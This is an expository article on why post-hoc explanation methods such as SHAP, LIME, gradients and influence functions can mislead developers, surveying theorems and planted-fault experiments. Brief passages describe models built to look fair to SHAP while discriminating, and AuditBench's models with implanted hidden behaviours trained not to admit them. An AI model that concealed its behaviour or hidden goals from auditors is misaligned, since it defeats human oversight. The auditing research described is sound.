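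Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 also give the same attribution, +3, in all three models. But if the patient's grade fell to 2, the score would fall by a point in model A, rise by a point in model B and stay the same in model C.

Model B gives two more points than A at grade 2 and compensates by giving two fewer at grade 4. The proof uses the same trick. One can choose any behaviour in a small region around the input, then alter the model elsewhere until the average returns to its old value. With a continuous feature, the compensating change can be far from the patient's input.

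Someone who sees only the +1 cannot tell model A from model B. If they answer "a lower grade would lower the score" with probability $q$, they are right about A with probability $q$ and right about B with probability $1-q$. These probabilities sum to 1 for any $q$, so tossing a coin does equally well on average across the two models. The theorem extends this result to identifying spurious features and to advising people on how to get a different decision.

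This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave like model B or how often a developer who trusted the attributions would be wrong. It also depends on the model class being rich. If the developer knew that the score was linear in the grade, only model A would be possible, and the developer could work out its slope exactly from the +1.

### How simple the model has to be

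If straight lines join the points, the three models have slopes of +1, −1 and 0 at grade 3, so a gradient would distinguish them. The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they aren't complete. But a tiny wiggle in the model can change the slope at one point without changing anything else of interest.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, treat these cases together. They start with all the models that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction, then discard those that would give a different explanation. If the remaining models can still produce every pattern of predictions on a random sample of other cases that the full set could, the explanation is uninformative. Their results for tabular data include:

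| Explanation | Uninformative when the model could be | Informative when |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | The slope is limited and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual found by an ordinary search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |
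| Counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest | None of these | Always, for these classes |

The nearest counterfactual is informative because every closer input must have the original label, but practical software rarely guarantees that it has found the nearest one. Reading more explanations doesn't help, since the negative results for gradients, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explanations.

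This standard is strict because it concerns what a user can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions to later work. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) supports a similar conclusion by showing that, for random functions, any explanation much simpler than the function must have substantial error. This result is further from practice because trained models are not random, and the patterns that make them useful may also make them easier to summarise.

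### Querying the model

The theorem still allows making the change of interest and running the model again. Scoring the patient with grade 2 instead of 3 gives 2, 4 or 3 points depending on the model, so one run is enough to identify it. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is concretely defined, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many complex attribution methods. A small number of evaluations can be enough. If a tenth of the changes within some range would flip a prediction, 50 random tries would miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time.

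A single query shows only how one change affects the model's output for one patient. By the standard of Günther and colleagues, it is no more informative about other patients than an ordinary counterfactual. To test the hypothesis about portable scanners, a developer should therefore switch the feature for a random sample of patients. With a sample of 1,000, the share whose flag changes is within about three percentage points of the share in the population sampled. The developer still needs the patients' outcomes to tell whether the effect is a mistake.

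Queries also require a change that someone can actually make, which rules out removing every trace of a hospital from an X-ray.

### Filling in missing features

Computing a Shapley value requires the model's output when only some features are known, but most models need a value for every feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the treatment of absent features among five choices that determine an attribution and that users rarely see. One way to handle absent features, the interventional version, is to fill them in with values from the whole population. The conditional version uses only values from cases that match the known features. The two versions agree when the features are independent but generally differ otherwise.

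Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and staff use the portable scanner for exactly those patients. One model gives a point for severe illness, and another gives a point for a portable scan. For a severely ill patient, the Shapley values are:

| What the model uses | Version | Severity | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scanner | Interventional | 0 | 0.5 |
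| Severity | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Scanner | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional version wrongly flags the sound model and can't distinguish it from the one that relies on the shortcut. The interventional version assesses both models correctly, but only by scoring severely ill patients without a portable scan, who don't exist in this hospital. A real model has learned nothing about such patients, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels "dog". If the explanation software blacks out pixels to represent missing features, its explanation of a real dog picture partly reflects that tendency.

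Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. They also show that, in the conditional version, adding an exact copy of a feature changes the original's credit, even if the predictions stay the same. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore report different numbers for a sensitive feature. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) favours the conditional approach and offers ways to learn realistic replacements for missing values. This avoids the impossible patients but doesn't prevent the false alarm in the table.

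The problem also appears with ordinary data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. The conditional version also gave credit to the seven unused features. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical, because no other patient then matched on any feature. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to fill the gaps from a single baseline case, which gives unused features zero credit. The user then has to choose the baseline, and in the hospital risk score that choice changed age's contribution from 0.1 to 0.7.

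Even a correct attribution can make a sound model look faulty. Suppose a laboratory reading equals the true level of a substance plus the machine's drift, and a second column records the drift. The best model for predicting illness subtracts the second column from the first. Drift is unrelated to illness, but a developer who removed it for that reason would make the predictions worse. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all assign importance to suppressors.

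### Biased models that look fair

Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can exploit these unrealistic inputs. Slack and colleagues (2020), whose work Kumar and colleagues describe, built models that discriminated on a protected feature when they scored realistic cases. The models behaved differently on the artificial mixtures that KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, uses to compute its values. The resulting explanations made the biased models look fair.

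A direct query could fail in the same way if changing one value produced a record that looked artificial. An auditor who suspects manipulation should therefore also compare decisions about real people who differ in the protected feature. Developers debugging their own models don't face deliberate deception, but a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data can still distort an explanation.

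### Where influence functions break down

Influence functions have a different weakness. They assume that the loss is convex and that training has reached its minimum. The loss of a deep network has flat regions, ridges and many separate minima, and developers often stop training before the model reaches any of them.

A model with one parameter, where the inverse Hessian is 1 divided by the curvature, is enough to show the consequences. If the loss gradient for one example is 1, adding a little weight $\varepsilon$ to that example makes training lower the parameter.

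- If the curvature of the total loss is 2, the formula predicts a move of $-\varepsilon/2$, which is in the right direction.
- If the curvature is −2, as on top of a ridge, the formula predicts $+\varepsilon/2$. The sign is wrong, so a helpful example can appear harmful.
- If the curvature is 0.001, the formula predicts a move of $-1{,}000\varepsilon$, which may be far outside the region where the approximation holds.

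A common repair is to add a constant to the curvature. Adding 3 turns −2 into 1 and corrects the sign, but the size of the score then depends on the choice of constant. With many parameters, the ranking of the examples can depend on it too.

If a network hasn't finished training, its parameters would also keep changing with further training, whatever the weight on the example. And since retraining from a different random start may lead to a different minimum of the loss, the effect of removing an example isn't a single number. The estimates can still be useful, as Koh and Liang's test on a small unconverged network showed. To check them, a developer can delete the highest-ranked examples, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from random deletions of the same size.

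### Methods that disagree

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied a gradient map, integrated gradients and LIME to a model that looks for security flaws in code. For the same prediction, one method gave the function name "wcscpy" a positive score, another gave it a negative score, and the third gave it a score near zero.

Deleting the words that each method ranks highest may not show which method is better. In another of their examples, the model was 100% confident that a piece of code was vulnerable. Removing the top fifth of the words lowered its confidence to 27.67% for the gradient map and 27.61% for integrated gradients, but removing a random fifth lowered it to 11.87%. Code with so many gaps resembles nothing in the training data, so the drop may reflect the damage more than the importance of the missing words. He and colleagues found that random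 deletion often scores best on this test when the data is complex.

Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is faulty. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which one is correct usually makes little sense, because each satisfies a different set of requirements. Even a method with a strong mathematical justification can conflict with a reasonable definition of relevance. Under one such definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some functions with yes/no inputs, Shapley values rank features that are irrelevant under this definition above relevant ones.

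Explanations can also change when the developer retrains on the same data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved, and checked by computer, that when features are correlated, no method can rank every feature while staying both faithful to each model and stable across retrained models. For example, different random seeds can produce equally good credit models that rank income and the ratio of debt to income in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between them, and a stable ranking must declare a tie. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

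Averaging over at least 25 models reduces reversals to below 1%, but the average no longer describes the particular model in use. The theorem concerns rankings for whole models rather than single predictions. Someone diagnosing one deployed model doesn't need the ranking to stay the same after retraining, but someone deciding whether to retrain has to consider that it could change, because the new model may rely on the other feature in the pair.

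### Hints, guarantees and readable models

Günther and colleagues describe local explanations as a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. Suppose one of 200 features is a shortcut and each takes an hour to test. Testing them in random order takes about 100 hours on average. If a method picks ten features to test first, and these include the shortcut only half the time, the average falls to about 56 hours.

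That saving depends on testing the suspects. A list of suspects alone can't show that a model has no fault, because an important feature can get no credit in a particular explanation, as prior admissions did in the risk score. An auditor who has to certify that a model is free of bias therefore also needs other evidence.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by construction instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. One example is an additive model, which is a sum of one curve per feature. A developer could read the table of blood-test grades from such a model and see that model B gives its highest score at grade 2. The developer would need the whole curve to do this. Günther and colleagues proved that a SHAP value alone is uninformative even for additive models if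 the curves can be arbitrarily jagged.

Additive models also make some guarantees practical to compute. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) recounts that finding the smallest set of features that provably determines a prediction is intractable for neural networks in general. For additive networks without interactions between features, the number of checks grows only linearly with the number of features.

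A readable model can still rely on a shortcut, as the hospital risk score may do. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build readable versions of many modern systems. In *Position*, which Rudin co-wrote, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer interpretable models where feasible. They acknowledge that large language models have no known interpretable design, and that explanations after the fact are often the only tools available for them.

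## Experiments with planted faults

The theorems show that an explanation can mislead a developer, but not how often this happens. Researchers can't measure that with an ordinary network, because they don't know for certain what it relies on and so can't judge whether an explanation is right. Instead, they plant a fault by altering the training data or the model, confirm that the model has the fault, and check whether an explanation points to it. They can also explain a sound model in the same way and count the false alarms.

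The drawback of planting a fault is that whoever chooses it knows where to look, while a developer with a real model often doesn't. An experiment can therefore show that an explanation helps confirm a suspected fault without showing that it would help anyone find an unknown one.

### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known planted fault comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. The researchers picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a classifier on features that an existing image network had extracted from the photographs. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

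They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

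No control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, since the researchers had just asked them how the classifier worked and both of its mistakes suggested it. *Two4Two* (2021), which offers synthetic images with planted biases for such experiments, also criticises the lack of a baseline and proposes a simple one, a grid of 150 images sorted by the model's score.

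*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment and added the controls it had lacked. In each of three rounds, 242 participants recruited online studied five pictures with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new pictures without any explanation. The model got half of the pictures wrong, so being able to tell a husky from a wolf did not help participants guess its predictions. While studying, some participants saw only the predictions, and others also saw a heat map. One group's heat map was unrelated to the model and marked the eye-catching parts of the picture.

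| Shown while studying | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Heat map unrelated to the model | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM (a coarse map from a late layer) | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

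These three methods beat predictions alone by a statistically significant margin, while plain gradients, integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the input did not. The comparison did not include LIME. The result makes it unlikely that the 2016 students learned only from looking a second time. However, it measures whether people can predict a model's output, not whether they decide to distrust the model.

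On a harder problem, the same procedure showed no benefit from any of the six methods. Participants had to predict the output of a standard image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows people where to look but not what matters there. A highlighted patch of snow is easy to interpret, but a highlighted ear could matter for its shape, size or colour, and the two kinds of fox have similar ears. The methods' faithfulness scores also didn't predict which ones would help people.

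### Four faults, fifteen methods

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether feature attributions could reveal four faults. To create the first, they pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests. A network trained on these pictures classified empty skies and bamboo forests correctly 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They scored each heat map with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the visual patterns of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Against an ideal map that highlights all of the background and none of the animal, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. A second, more lenient comparison used a target that partly consists of the method's own map for the background without an animal. Every method scored at least 0.78 on it, and one of the SmoothGrad variants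 scored highest, at 0.98. A high score on this comparison may mean little more than that adding the animal hardly changes the map. Most of the methods highlighted the background, but the lenient scores overstate how well they did so.

For the second fault, the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures. They compared the heat map of a mislabelled picture with the map from a model trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so the maps gave almost no sign of the error. This is to be expected, since a bird occupies the same part of the picture whatever its label.

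Influence scores seem better suited to finding wrong labels. In a small side test with 50 examples, a developer who checked the training data in order of each example's influence on its own loss would have had to go through 11% of it on average, compared with about half in a random order. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this needs much more testing.

The third fault was the partial loss of a network's trained weights. The researchers simulated it by replacing the weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A faithful map should change a great deal. But the maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods, which keep only positive contributions as they work back through the network, stayed nearly the same. A developer using these methods could see a normal explanation from a broken model.

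Finally, they gave networks a kind of picture that was missing from their training data. Gradient maps for pictures of clothes looked fairly similar whether the network had learned from clothes, handwritten digits, or birds and dogs (an SSIM of 0.70 in both comparisons), but the rankings of the pixels were almost uncorrelated. A person looking at the heat map would probably miss the problem, even though comparing the rankings revealed it.

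The human part of the study involved 54 people from a university mailing list, most with some experience of machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 whether each model was ready for sale. Everyone saw the pictures, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of heat map. The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
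|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model with random labels, but they did so because its predictions were wrong. They also relied on the predictions to reject a model with a randomised last layer and one tested on unfamiliar breeds. Random labels are a much cruder fault than the 10% of flipped labels in the first part of the study. Participants never saw that subtler fault.

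Heat maps mattered much only for the background shortcut. Most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some still recommended the model. The experiment had no group without heat maps, so it can't show how many people would have become suspicious just from seeing every beagle in a canyon and every pug on a highway.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The participants in 2020 had no warning about which faults to expect, but the numerical tests assumed that the developer already knew where the shortcut was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background as planted signals, each marking a single class in a set of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. In the hand X-rays, for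 example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they computed a spurious score. They took images that the model had not put in the marked class, added the signal, and counted how many moved into that class. A model with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty. A model counted as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They then used three measures of an explanation method's reliability:

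- Known-signal detection compares the faulty model's explanation of an image that contains the signal with an ideal explanation that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern compares the explanations that the faulty and sound models produce for an image without the signal. A high score is bad, because nothing in the explanation would alert a developer who has only such images.
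- False alarm compares the two models' explanations of an image with the signal. A high score is again bad, because the sound model then looks faulty. A variant compares the sound model's explanation with the ideal one for the faulty model.

The false alarms are the most serious finding. This table gives the similarity between each model's heat maps and a map that highlights only the tag:

| Method | Hands: faulty | Hands: sound | Knees: faulty | Knees: sound | Dogs: faulty | Dogs: sound |
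|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The results for faulty models alone don't show that the methods work, because the sound models' maps often match the tag almost as well. For dogs, the plain gradient matches the tag better when the model ignores it. A developer who suspected the tag and checked a few tagged images could easily conclude that a sound model was faulty. Part of the similarity may come from the measure itself, since two mostly blank maps resemble each other wherever both are blank. This could inflate the scores for both kinds of model, and it makes the small gaps between them hard to interpret.

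The blur defeated all four methods even when the researchers knew about it. Known-signal detection was between 0.13 and 0.35.

The evidence on unknown signals is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. For the tag, the first three methods in the table had cause-for-concern scores of 0.32 to 0.42, which mostly indicate weak similarity. The faulty and sound models therefore produced different maps, even for images without a tag. Only the scores for guided backpropagation, 0.64 to 0.75, clearly fit the claim that the explanations looked alike.

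That difference would still be hard to use, because a developer normally has one model and no sound version to compare it with. Two sound models trained from different random starts might also differ as much, and a strange map of an untagged hand doesn't suggest that a tag is the problem.

The cause-for-concern measure also assumes that the developer never explains an image containing the signal. This is too pessimistic for a common shortcut, because held-out data usually contain the same pattern as the training data. A developer who explained a few X-rays of young children would see the tags even without suspecting them beforehand. The assumption is more realistic when the signal is rare or the developer receives the model without its training data.

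The study also tested TCAV, a method that explains a whole class instead of a single prediction. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, and TCAV measures how sensitive the class score is to the network's internal representation of that concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it had difficulty detecting the blur. Its scores for ordinary concepts such as finger joints did not reveal that a model also relied on a tag, so TCAV can only find a fault that somebody has thought to test for.

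Influence scores had a similar limitation. When the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images did too, but a developer has to choose a test image with the signal and notice what those training images have in common. One standard quality check, the share of top-ranked training images in the test image's class, improved when the model was faulty.

### With and without a warning

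Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5 for deployment. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group received an explicit warning about possible spurious signals and the other did not. The median ratings were:

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
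|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from predictions alone. The researchers nonetheless conclude that no method was effective without a warning, and that only TCAV was effective with one. This is right if "effective" means that people reject the faulty model, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

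People who saw influential training images gave the faulty and sound models the same median rating. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, whether or not they had a warning. For TCAV, the warning lowered both ratings by a point, so participants may have rejected the faulty model as much from general caution as from a better understanding of the fault. A few people can shift a median on a five-point scale by a whole point. Still, the SmoothGrad and TCAV explanations seem to have given participants some information about the unknown fault, but not enough for a typical participant to block the model.

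### Planted words and coughs

Words are easier to plant than visual signals because they have definite boundaries. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) invented tokens that were absent from their data and made them determine the label of some training texts. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, a token did so only if a second one was also present, and in the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. The last two versions resemble real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where none of the words means much alone.

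The researchers trained two kinds of language model on datasets enlarged by 20% with added examples. To check that the models had learned the planted faults, they tested them on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. These models all scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

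Bastings and colleagues scored each method by how high it ranked the planted tokens. If the shortcut is a pair of tokens and an explanation ranks them first and seventh, precision is 50%, because one of the top two tokens belongs to the shortcut. A developer would have to read seven tokens to see the whole shortcut. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT, a widely used language model.

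The results depended significantly on seemingly minor settings, such as how to combine the many gradient values for one word into a single score, or which baseline to use for integrated gradients. Different methods also gave contradictory scores, as they did for the function name "wcscpy". In one film review, "eastwood" got the highest score from one version of the gradient and the lowest from LIME. The ranking of methods may change with the model or the kind of shortcut, so such a test is useful for choosing a method and its settings for one model and one suspected kind of shortcut.

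An experiment with speech had a more encouraging result. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, added a cough at a random point in every recording labelled "happy". The model's AUC for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which would look like a large improvement to anyone unaware of the coughs. The researchers then fitted a surrogate model, as LIME does, but silenced short stretches of sound instead of removing words. Its scores located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 would be chance.

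Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. This is plausible, since a cough is easy to recognise once someone listens to the highlighted moment, but they didn't test it on people. In one example, the explanation for a model trained without the added coughs gave most weight to the word "great", but also some to the cough. They think the explanation was accurate. The model had probably heard few coughs in training, so an unexpected one affected its output a little.

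That example shows why false alarms are hard to define. A model can react to a strange input without having learned a shortcut, and a faithful explanation should then assign the input some importance. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes tests with the same problem. They add a bright pixel to the corner of test images, or the word "peach" to test sentences, and check whether explanations wrongly treat the addition as important. To know whether an explanation is wrong, one also has to remove the pixel or word and see whether the output changes.

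### Faults that grow

The tests so far compare an explanation with a fault that is either present or absent. He and colleagues use planted faults differently, to avoid the problem that deleting parts of an input makes it unlike the training data. An automatic detector flagged about 10% of ordinary test images as unlike the training data, compared with 64% of images after a deletion test and almost 100% of images that kept only their most important pixels on a black background.

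Their alternative is to change the model or input gradually and check whether the explanation changes in step. The planted fault is a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, that makes the model predict a class the researchers have chosen. They run three tests:

1. Train the trigger into a model and save copies along the way. As the trigger's effect on the output grows, more of it should appear among the features that the explanation ranks highest.
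2. Take a model that has learned the trigger and reveal the trigger bit by bit, from 10% to 100%. The explanation should again cover more of it as the model's confidence rises.
3. Train an ordinary model without a trigger. As the loss settles down, the explanations should settle down too.

A correlation of 1 means the two trends match perfectly. In one example of the first test, plain gradients scored 0.979 and LIME 0.607. In one example of the second, integrated gradients scored 0.948, but plain gradients scored −0.880, meaning they covered less of the trigger as its effect grew. How good a method looks can therefore depend on which test is used.

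Across three image data sets, integrated gradients and a variant that also averages over noisy copies of each image did consistently well. LIME and the sampling version of SHAP got worse as the images became more complex, and ranked last on the most complex set. Integrated gradients also did well on film reviews but poorly on a detector of malicious PDF files, where the input features are all 0 or 1.

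He and colleagues then checked whether their tests can identify a good method for debugging. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes in front of coasts and cats in bedrooms. It correctly classified 90% of backgrounds without an object, but only 58% of objects without a background. For this network, the noise-averaging variant scored better on their tests than ordinary integrated gradients, and its maps matched the background more closely, with an SSIM of 0.81 against 0.25.

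This is weaker support than it seems, because the target map assumes that only the background matters. Integrated gradients highlighted both the aeroplane and the sky. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the network's prediction followed the background about 65% of the time and the object the other 35%. Both evidently had some effect, so the lower-scoring integrated gradients map may have been partly right. Even when researchers have planted a fault and know that the model relies on the shortcut, they don't know whether it also relies on something else.

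### Looking for an unknown fault

In all the better experiments, the researchers verified the planted fault without using explanations. They showed the network empty backgrounds, added a tag and counted how many predictions changed, or tested the model on texts where only the planted words mattered. A developer who already suspects a particular fault can run the same kinds of tests and has little need for a heat map. Explanations would be more valuable for finding faults that nobody suspects, but there is least evidence for this use.

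In these experiments, whether people discovered the fault depended on how obvious the signal was. Most of the 2016 students mentioned the snow, and people who saw a heat map learned to predict the outputs of a model that relied on it. Participants in 2022 who weren't warned became only slightly more doubtful. Colin and colleagues also mention an experiment in which people tried to identify the features that biased a model, using synthetic images. Neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations helped more than having no explanation.

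With an automatic search, no one has to guess the fault, but the search can find only what it covers. ACE, for example, cuts images into pieces and treats groups of similar pieces as candidate concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the cutting step isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Text is more promising because a program can check a proposed pattern on every example. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model read unlabelled training examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a small true-or-false test in code. Their system keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then has a language model rewrite texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and measures whether the classifier's output changes.

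The system was tested on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. These classifiers had no planted faults, but earlier research had established that such classifiers rely on negation words and on overlap between the sentences, and the system found both patterns. The final step mattered because a model does not always use the patterns in the data. Of ten patterns, BERT relied on nine, while RoBERTa, a related model, relied on only six. On a sentiment task, the system found patterns but reported that the classifier used none of them.

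This is stronger evidence of discovery than a heat map of a known signal, but the biases in this data set are famous, so the language model that proposed the patterns may have read about them. Planting an obscure pattern would be a fairer test. The method also can't find shortcuts that are hard to write as a short piece of code.

*AuditBench* (2026) uses planted faults to test ways of finding unknown problems in large language models. It consists of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, and some of the models were also trained not to admit to those behaviours. An AI agent investigates each model with a choice of tools. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and collect the answers. The most effective of these used other language models to generate varied prompts.

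Some tools that worked well in isolation failed to improve the agent's results. Similarly, in the image experiments, maps that pointed to the background didn't reliably lead participants to reject the model. How the researchers implanted a behaviour also had a large effect. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, so a tool's success rate on planted faults depends partly on how they were planted.

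## Failures found in real models

When nobody has deliberately planted a fault in a model, an explanation can only suggest that one exists, and someone has to confirm it by editing the input or testing the model on other data. The best-known cases involve photographs and medical images.

### A copyright tag on horse pictures

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small image patches to a linear model. The network was better overall, but the two were almost level on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

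The researchers explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method passes the output score back through the model, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The resulting pixel scores add up, at least roughly, to the output score.

The heat maps marked the horse and rider for the network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they marked the bottom-left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and apparently nobody had noticed during the years researchers used these pictures as a benchmark.

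In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) edited pictures to confirm that a Fisher vector classifier relied on a tag to recognise horses. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer labelled it "horse", while the neural network's answer hardly changed. The classifier also labelled a sports car "horse" after they pasted the tag onto the picture. In the test set, it recognised a considerably larger share of the horse pictures with a tag than of those without.

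Bach and colleagues ran all their experiments on PASCAL VOC, so they didn't measure the expected drop on horse pictures from elsewhere. They also didn't repair the classifier, but advised choosing another model or extending the data until the tag no longer helps.

### From single heat maps to a pattern

One heat map can't show how often a classifier relies on a tag. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a series of normal-looking heat maps can't establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) add in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that what a person finds in a large set of heat maps depends on their perception and knowledge of the subject.

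Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, sorts the heat maps first:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the scores within each square.
3. Link each map to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Use the links to divide the maps into groups, and estimate how many distinct groups there are.
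5. Look at examples from each group and work out what the classifier is responding to.

Step 4 uses spectral clustering. Let $W$ be a table with a 1 wherever two maps have a link and 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L=D-W$ equals the number of groups that have no links between them. With four maps, where the only links join map 1 to map 2 and map 3 to map 4,

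$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually overlap a little. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. The jump after the second value, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.

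SpRAy found four groups of heat maps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The heat maps marked a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape. Clustering the pictures themselves in the same way found only one group, so the heat maps supplied information that the pictures alone did not. The eigenvalues also help a developer decide which classes to inspect. When the researchers used them to rank the 20 classes by how clearly their heat maps fell into groups, "horse" came first and "boat" second. The classifier recognised boats mainly by the water around them.

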